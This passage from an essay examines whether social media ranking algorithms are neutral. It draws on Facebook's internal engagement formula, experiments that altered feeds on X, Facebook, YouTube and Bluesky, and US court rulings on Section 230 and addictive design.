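Anger does not always increase engagement, either. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of Facebook posts in six countries, found that negative news posts were shared as often as other news posts but received fewer comments and reactions. The results varied widely between outlets, so the Spanish parties may still have been right about attacks on their opponents.

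Facebook defended itself in the staff memo by arguing that American polarisation had been growing for decades before social media existed, and had fallen in some countries where many people use it. This is a good argument against the claim that the formula caused polarisation, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that the formula rewarded attacks. To measure how much a ranking formula changes what people see and feel, researchers need experiments that give randomly chosen users a different feed.

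### What staff proposed and what Facebook changed

In 2017, before it introduced the MSI measure, Facebook began to count a reaction as five likes. One staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts.

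Staff then proposed that several reactions, including the angry one, should count for no more than a like, or for nothing. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide. Merrill and Oremus quote an employee who later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" against treating emotions differently. There was a case for caution, since another employee had pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry.

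Facebook had already reduced all reactions from 5 points to 4 in 2018. In 2020 it cut them to 1.5, after finding that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Public relations seems to have played a part. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff asked the communications team whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend. After the change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they stayed as active on Facebook.

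Another proposal concerned what staff called "downstream MSI". The algorithm ranked a post higher if it predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share the post. A user might therefore see a post because friends of her friends were likely to argue about it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

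Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a month-long test planned for countries at risk of violence. Staff would remove the boost from all posts for some users and limit reshares for others, then judge the results by the amount of inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

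In August 2021 the company went further for political posts and began to put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share them. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company post with later updates, attributes the change to users wanting less politics in their feeds. People who experienced the change told the company that they saw less content they did not find valuable. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

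*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news fell over those years, while reactions to pages about sport, entertainment and shopping did not. In January 2025 Meta stopped limiting the reach of news and political content, and the decline ended.

### What the formula was for

To find the formula's selected function, we have to ask why Facebook kept it, whatever its authors intended.

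Facebook tested the formula at several strengths on some of its users before the launch. According to an internal note from 2019, most of the company's measures improved during 2018, including social interactions, daily users and revenue. In India, however, the formula reduced the number of people who used Facebook each day on Android phones, and staff wrote that the company could make up the loss by relying on the formula less and recommending more video. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries for this kind of mix.

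So Facebook kept the formula where it raised activity and weakened it where it didn't. This is strong evidence that the formula's selected function was to raise activity, and that would have been its function even if every engineer had cared only about friendship.

It doesn't follow that provoking anger was one of the formula's functions. People often keep a thing despite some of its effects, or without noticing them. The Consilience Project gives the example of phone GPS, which weakens its users' sense of direction although nobody designed it to. People keep GPS because it gets them where they are going, and they would still keep it if it left their sense of direction intact. Anger on Facebook would be different if it helped the formula raise activity, and it may have, since quarrels produce long comments.

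The downstream boost comes closest to this. It favoured posts that would set off comments and further reshares, and Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. Under Zuckerberg's condition, the boost would stay if removing it reduced interactions too much. If quarrels and false stories produced much of that activity, they helped to keep the boost in place. This is plausible but unproven, because there is no public figure for how many interactions would have been lost.

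The angry reaction is more famous but a worse example. Activity did not fall when Facebook cut its weight to zero, so by then the extra anger was probably not benefiting the company. Facebook seems to have kept the weight through 2019 because it was reluctant to treat some emotions as better than others. It probably introduced the weight to promote the new buttons, since Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook often gave high weights to features it wanted people to adopt.

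Some of the harm was accidental. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Facebook demoted many bad posts by halving their scores, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after the cut. Nothing suggests that Facebook kept this flaw because it was good for business.

Like Facebook with its formula, the parties were also selecting what to keep. A Spanish party that drops its gentle posts and repeats its attacks keeps the attacks because they get attention, whatever it would prefer to write. Political posts can therefore become harsher even if neither Facebook nor the parties want them to.

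### The company's choice

A defender of neutrality can object that all of this describes the company, not the software. The software multiplied predictions by weights and added the results. People at Facebook chose the weights, ran the tests and decided how much activity they were willing to lose. If the formula had a function because Facebook kept it for a reason, that reason and any values behind it were Facebook's.

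This is right about responsibility. Heyndels even says that one purpose of attributing values to artefacts is to remind makers that they are responsible for what they make. Facebook's lack of bad intentions is also a weaker excuse for the period after 2018, because its own researchers had by then described the harm. Someone who keeps playing the drums at midnight after the neighbours complain may not intend to keep them awake, but he knows that he is doing so.

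The objection is less convincing as an account of what the formula did. Facebook wanted friends to talk to each other, but the formula counted long comments, which were not always a sign of that. Mosseri had said that a comment someone was goaded into making was not meaningful, yet it would earn 30 points unless another part of the system caught it. The Polish party's staff could try different posts to find out what the formula rewarded. Anyone trying to predict their next posts needed to know the weights, and would have been misled by Zuckerberg's announcement.

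The defender can accept this and still deny that a tendency to reward attacks is a value. Raising activity seems more like a knife's function of cutting than a sea dike's function of protecting people, because the activity can be condolences or insults. If Facebook left the downstream boost in place because quarrels kept people commenting, its harm was not just a side effect. But Pitt never relied on effects being unintended, and he could still ask why an effect that explains a feature's survival should count as a value in the code.

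## Experiments that change the ranking on X, Facebook and YouTube

A company criticised for its ranking formula can also reply that an angry feed only reflects angry people, since users write the posts and software trained on their clicks decides the order. Tim Cook made this argument more broadly when he likened technology to a mirror.

Research on misinformation gives the mirror reply some support. In their review *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues conclude that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that those who see a lot are a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. They also think it is a mistake to hold algorithms largely responsible for this exposure.

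To test the reply, researchers can take the same users, and as far as possible the same posts, and change only the order.

### What people click and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. One timeline held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user, and the other held the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

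The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tweet picked by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other timeline. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile (by 0.24 each), and people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17).

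The algorithm showed users more anger than they would have seen just from following the accounts they chose. But they might have wanted the angriest tweets from those accounts, so Milli and colleagues also asked them about each tweet and whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks (by 0.06), but they liked its political picks less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. For political tweets, the feed therefore seems to have reflected what held people's attention better than what they said they wanted.

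A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this using the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry, less sad and less partisan than the engagement timeline.

However, nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would lose Republicans' tweets, perhaps including polite ones, but still see other Democrats' insults aimed at Republicans. The new order also made no significant difference to how users felt about either side, compared with the engagement timeline.

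Each tweet could get only one of three scores, so there were many ties. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, attacks on the other side became much rarer, and users did not see more from their own side. But this preference was the researchers' own, since users had given the tied tweets the same score.

The simulation drew on only 20 tweets per user, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, including more civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the simulation didn't change anyone's real feed.

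A later experiment did change people's feeds, on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build their own rankings. William Brady, who had earlier studied how likes encourage outrage, led a team that randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, by up to about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with this feed came to think that the users around them were more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

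A summary of the experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports that only 13.6% of participants ever interacted with toxic posts and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of these interactions. This fits Budak and colleagues' account of a narrow fringe. It also suggests a problem for the mirror reply, because a feed that learns from reactions may mostly reflect the few people who react.

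### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking of only one kind of content on X. Affective polarisation is dislike of people in the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

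The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in summer 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

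The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly have warmed ratings by anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. But it is reassuring that seeing fewer hostile posts and seeing more had opposite effects of similar size.

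During the experiment, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in one group and rose by about 5 in the other, according to short surveys inside the feed. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

So the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, even when they don't notice the change. This does not show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than they would be without it. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts got no more than other political posts. An algorithm optimised for engagement might therefore show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

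Piccardi and colleagues studied only people who identified with a party, used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content. They changed the feeds for seven days, so we can't tell whether the effect would grow, persist or wear off.

### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in their main sample had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

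Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But among the roughly 3,800 people who had started on the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since this group was about three times as large as the other.

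Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow may explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed conservative posts 20% more often, liberal posts 3% more often, posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. After people switched to the algorithm, they were more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what the algorithm had led them to.

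This is a serious problem for the mirror reply. The company can say that users choose whom to follow, but the ranking caused some of those choices.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted to the algorithm differently from people who had kept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The shift in views seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The results apply to X in 2023, since its owner can change the algorithm at any time.

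For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment with Meta that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this result is to be expected, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed before the experiment switched it off.

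Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the Meta experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The algorithmic feed used as the comparison therefore changed partway through, and Guess and colleagues did not report this.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using different Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues later found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during an overlapping period. They argue that the emergency changes may explain much of the gap between the two feeds.

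If we set the chronological feed's untrustworthy content at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59. If the emergency measures reduced that figure by 24%, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78 without them. So Facebook's ordinary algorithm might still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large. The two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, so the exact figures mean little.

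The criticism also makes the lack of change in attitudes less informative. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, and the usual version might have had effects that this comparison missed. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* raises the broader concern that a company that controls the data may have an interest in the results.

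The same collaboration published another study in July 2026. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), removing untrustworthy content from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs. But most users had seen little of this content, so removing it could not have changed their feeds much. The misinformation researcher who wrote the UTS article fears that platforms will use the study to clear themselves of blame.

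### Bots that take over a person's YouTube account

The best evidence for the mirror reply comes from YouTube. People who watch extremist videos there may have been led to them by recommendations, as critics suspected, or may have gone looking for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two causes with programs that watch videos in a person's place, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

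Researchers selected the viewing histories of 125 people from the browsing records of nearly 88,000 Americans. Of these people, 32 watched mainly centrist news and 93 watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

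The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

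This is good evidence that YouTube was not drawing the average viewer towards extremes in early 2023. However, it does not show that the recommendations simply reflected what viewers wanted. If YouTube offers a far-right viewer more moderate videos than she would have chosen, it is not just following her preferences.

YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, and said the change cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. If so, the redesign had a large effect on what people watched, and the experiment tested only the milder design.

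The comparison also has a weakness, because the real people had used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, and YouTube may have suggested some of the videos that Hosseinmardi and colleagues count as a person's own choices. The experiment shows what happens when someone follows only recommendations, but it doesn't show what she would have watched without them. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

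### Ranking by what both sides value

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. A simple version scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less. The table uses invented figures for two parties with equal numbers of supporters.

| Post | Party A's supporters who like it | Party B's supporters who like it | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
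| An attack on Party B | 40% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| A guide to claiming flood relief | 18% | 16% | 17% | 16% |

The attack ranks first by average approval, but the guide ranks first by the lower figure. Real systems have to estimate these reactions, for example by prompting a language model to predict how a typical supporter of each party would react to a post.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several versions of this idea on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each person either the platform's usual feed or one of five alternatives:

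- The extension moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- It did the same but also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats.
- It replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
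- It added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed would be less polarised than about 51% of the control group, instead of 50%. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the American trend. People became warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side.

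People with the altered feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the feeds that added news and those that challenged stereotypes.

These results are better evidence for changing the ranking than for bridging. Only the added news and the version that moved hostile posts down as well as constructive ones up had a statistically significant effect on polarisation by themselves. The posts that both parties were supposed to like, which are closest to the idea of bridging, had no clear effect, although all five estimates pointed in the same direction. The researchers also found no effect on empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence. Many participants had dropped out of the surveys by the end, though dropout did not differ noticeably between groups.

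The third feed in Brady's Bluesky experiment took a related approach, giving less weight to frequent posters and making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. People who used it saw less outrage than people with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a controlled online experiment by Jason Burton and his colleagues that also found benefits from alternatives to engagement ranking.

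Bridging has a political drawback that these experiments do not measure. A post about an injustice to a minority may do badly because the majority does not want to hear about it. In 1955, a call to join the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, would have scored very low among the city's white residents. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. But if a post needs approval from both sides, it can fail because one side dislikes it, whether it is an insult or an unwelcome truth.

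### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether ranking affects how people feel about the opposing party.

| Study | What changed | Length | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter's picks against the latest tweets | One sitting | Worse about opponents after reading Twitter's picks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards opponents |
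| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative feeds | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Meta's algorithms off | 3 months | No detectable change |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after each tweet, and that reaction may fade within minutes. The anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had faded by the final survey. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but not in feelings about the parties, perhaps because most adults have had years to make up their minds about the parties but may not yet have a firm view of a new criminal case.

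The effect of changing a feed also depends on the kind of change. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts people would have seen and left most other posts in place. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it showed people less uncivil content but more political content.

Altering feeds for six months did not have a clearly larger effect on polarisation than altering them for seven days, but the two experiments changed different things and measured polarisation differently, so we can't tell whether effects build up over time.

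All of the field experiments may also underestimate the importance of ranking, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose Facebook had given one Polish user in a thousand a chronological feed in 2019. The party that had made its posts more negative to suit the formula would still have been writing for the other 999, and its attacks would still have reached that one user, in chronological order.

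Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation more, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but they could not test it. People might also learn to exploit the new ranking, as parties did with Facebook's 2018 formula.

### Whether any order of posts is neutral

A chronological feed favours people who post often, though it may seem neutral because it takes no account of what a post says or who likes it. Suppose someone follows a friend who posts once a day and a news site that posts 39 times, and reads only the ten latest posts. If the posts arrive at random times, she has a one in four chance of seeing her friend's post, and the news site fills the rest of her feed. Gauthier and colleagues found something like this on X, where news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological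 feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones.

Turning the algorithm off does not restore the feed people would have had without it. The chronological feed still depends on whom they follow, which the algorithm may have influenced. After seven weeks with X's algorithm, people's chronological feeds had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched to it.

Other simple rules have biases of their own. A random order gives every post the same chance, so it still favours people who post a lot. Showing one post from each account would treat the friend and the news site equally, but it would reward anyone who opened ten accounts. When there are more posts than a person can read, any rule for ordering them will suit some people better than others.

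Brady's feed favours constructive posts over toxic ones, which is a decision about content. Yet he says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the feed involves no top-down decision about content and merely evens out users' voices. Evening out voices also reflects a decision that people who post constantly should not dominate, which those people might dispute.

If no order is neutral, measures of bias depend on what we compare a feed with. X's algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts than a chronological feed did, but the figure would probably be different if the comparison were a random order or a feed that users had rated. The reply that a feed only mirrors its users has the same difficulty, because users' clicks, their stated wishes and the opinions they share with opponents are all real facts about them, and each produces a different feed. Stafford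 writes in *Another algorithm is possible* that a different algorithm would change "which aspects of our nature are reflected back at us".

A defender of the platforms could make a weaker claim, that a rule is neutral if it ignores people's viewpoints, even if its effects are uneven. A first-come, first-served queue is neutral in this sense, although it favours people with free mornings. So is chronological order, though Brady's feed may not be. Facebook's 2018 formula is also largely neutral in this sense because it ignored what comments said, but it still rewarded attacks.

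## Neutral tool or defective product: the courts on addictive design

American judges were calling websites "neutral tools" long before anyone sued over an addictive feed. They meant neutral in roughly the weaker sense, as a chronological feed is because it treats every post alike. The label affects who pays when a user is harmed. The company can tell an injured user to sue whoever posted the harmful content if its feed is a neutral tool, but it may have to compensate her itself if the feed is a defective product, as a carmaker would for faulty brakes.

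### Why platforms are not liable for users' posts

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its bulletin boards, partly because Prodigy screened messages for offensive language. Four years earlier CompuServe, a rival that did no screening, had won a similar case. Under these rulings, a service faced less legal risk if it did not try to remove anything.

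In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. As Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) points out, the same protection covers the smallest forum and anyone who forwards an email.

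Section 230 covers only information provided by others, so a company that helps create unlawful content is still responsible for it. Plaintiffs who sue over a website's design must show either that the design helped create the unlawful content or that their claim is not about publishing.

### Menus, matches and neutral tools

The phrase "neutral tools" comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a housing website. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. A federal appeals court in California ruled that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filtering, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory information. Section 230 did protect the site's blank box for additional comments, although some users wrote discriminatory remarks there.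 The judges contrasted the site's questions with an ordinary search engine, which works the same way for any search, even when a bigot uses it to look for a "white roommate".

The judges were not relying on the neutrality thesis, which would make every tool neutral. They thought that a design could be neutral or not, and found one of each kind on the same website. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a flatmate.)

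Later courts extended this reasoning to algorithms. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's software had brought Hamas and its sympathisers together by suggesting friends and content. Two of the three appeal judges held that Section 230 protected Facebook. They considered its algorithms neutral because the software matched people with content in the same way whatever the content was. The third, Robert Katzmann, thought that the suggestions were Facebook's own message, even if others had written the content. He compared them to a call from an acquaintance who has read everything by two authors and tells one of them that they would get on.

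In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held only that the companies had not knowingly given the attackers substantial help by treating Islamic State like any other user. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The case was not about Section 230, and in a companion case the court declined to decide whether that law covers recommendations.

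This reasoning works best when the complaint is about a particular kind of content. An algorithm that treats terrorists and gardeners alike does not favour the terrorists. But treating all content alike does not answer a complaint about lost sleep, because the algorithm can still keep people awake until two in the morning with whatever they happen to like.

### The speed filter and the blackout challenge

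In 2017 two teenagers and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that printed the user's current speed on a photo or video. The boys' parents argued that the app encouraged dangerous driving. They said Snapchat gave its users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and that many users believed, perhaps wrongly, that they would get one for recording a speed above 100.

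In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which had also decided the Roommates.com case, ruled that Section 230 did not block the parents' claim. They were suing Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product, not as the publisher of anyone's photo. Their complaint would have been the same if the boys had never sent the picture to anybody. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective.

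The claim in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is harder to separate from content. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had shown her a video of the challenge in her For You feed, although she had not searched for it. Another user made the video, so Nylah's mother would probably have lost under the reasoning in *Force*. But a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Katzmann had made a similar argument.

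State courts have also begun to accept claims about design. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design and run their own products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

### Tool or editor

The judges in *Anderson* relied on an argument that the platforms themselves had recently made. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or rank posts, and trade groups whose members include Meta and Google challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but most of the justices agreed with the industry that when a platform selects and orders posts by its own standards, the First Amendment protects this as expression,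 much as it protects a newspaper editor's choices. The justices left open whether it also protects a feed that responds only to how users behave.

The companies defended their algorithms as agnostic about content when victims of terrorism sued them, and as editorial judgement when states tried to regulate them. These defences conflict, because editorial judgement involves favouring some content over other content. The judges in *Anderson* concluded that if a feed is the platform's own expression, it can't also be merely someone else's information.

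The two defences are easier to reconcile than they seem. Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect services like Prodigy that exercised editorial judgement, so a company doesn't need to be neutral to qualify. The judges in *Force* also said that arranging other people's material is part of publishing. A platform could therefore stop calling itself neutral and argue that it is an editor whom Congress chose to protect. This is a respectable legal argument, but a platform that makes it can no longer claim that its feed is a neutral tool.

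### The Los Angeles trial

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley, brought the first case in which an American jury decided whether social media companies were liable for addictive design. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Hers was a bellwether case, one of several that a court tries first to help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth.

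The plaintiff's lawyers said that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had turned the apps into a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The comparison suits beauty filters less well than some of the other features, because a slot machine has no equivalent. If a filter that smooths a girl's skin and narrows her nose does harm, it is probably by changing how she sees her own face.

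Kaley argued that the apps' design made her addicted and that the addiction worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance (MLex, 2026). Meta and YouTube blamed divorce and verbal abuse in her family, trouble at school and difficulties with other people (MLex, 2026). YouTube also said that she had barely used the platform (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids*, 2026).

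The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm. Under California law, that means more than a trivial factor, but it need not be the only cause. Both accounts could therefore be true. A child who is unhappy at home may be more likely to spend all day on her phone, and a design that makes it hard to stop may then harm her more than it would a happier child. Gambling machines seem to work similarly, since they do the most damage to people who are already vulnerable.

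This is much harder to establish for one person than for a group. The Netflix experiment could compare viewers who had autoplay with viewers who didn't, but nobody can observe how Kaley would have turned out if she had grown up with a plainer Instagram. The jurors had to infer the difference from testimony and documents. *Meta and YouTube designed addictive products that harmed young people, jury finds* reports that they split ten to two on every question, which was enough for a verdict because California civil cases require only nine of twelve votes.

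On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. This brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

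On 9 June, the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies' requests to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". She also rejected a First Amendment defence, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

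ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. A higher court could overturn the verdict without disputing the jury's findings about Kaley if it decides that Section 230 or the First Amendment should have prevented the trial.

### Negligence and embodied values

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and only people and organisations can take care. A defender of the strong neutrality thesis can therefore accept the whole verdict. Pitt has always located values in people's decisions, and the jury faulted two companies for their decisions. The punitive damages depended even more on the companies' attitude. Kuhl found substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of children who used Instagram, in a passage the plaintiff's lawyers quote in Social Media Victims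 Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

The verdict is more of a problem for the view that users alone are to blame for what they do with a technology. The jury heard that argument in the form of Kaley's family troubles and still found the companies partly responsible. However, the verdict doesn't prove that they were, any more than a verdict in their favour would have proved that they weren't.

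Kuhl's remark that design features harmed Kaley sounds more like a claim about the object. But a thing can cause harm without embodying a bad value, as a drought does. To show that a design embodies one, a critic would also need to show what its features were for, and a trial can help by making internal documents public. The jurors saw documents about how Meta and Google sought to attract younger users. These are evidence of the design's purpose, although wanting to attract teenagers is not the same as wanting to make them unable to stop.

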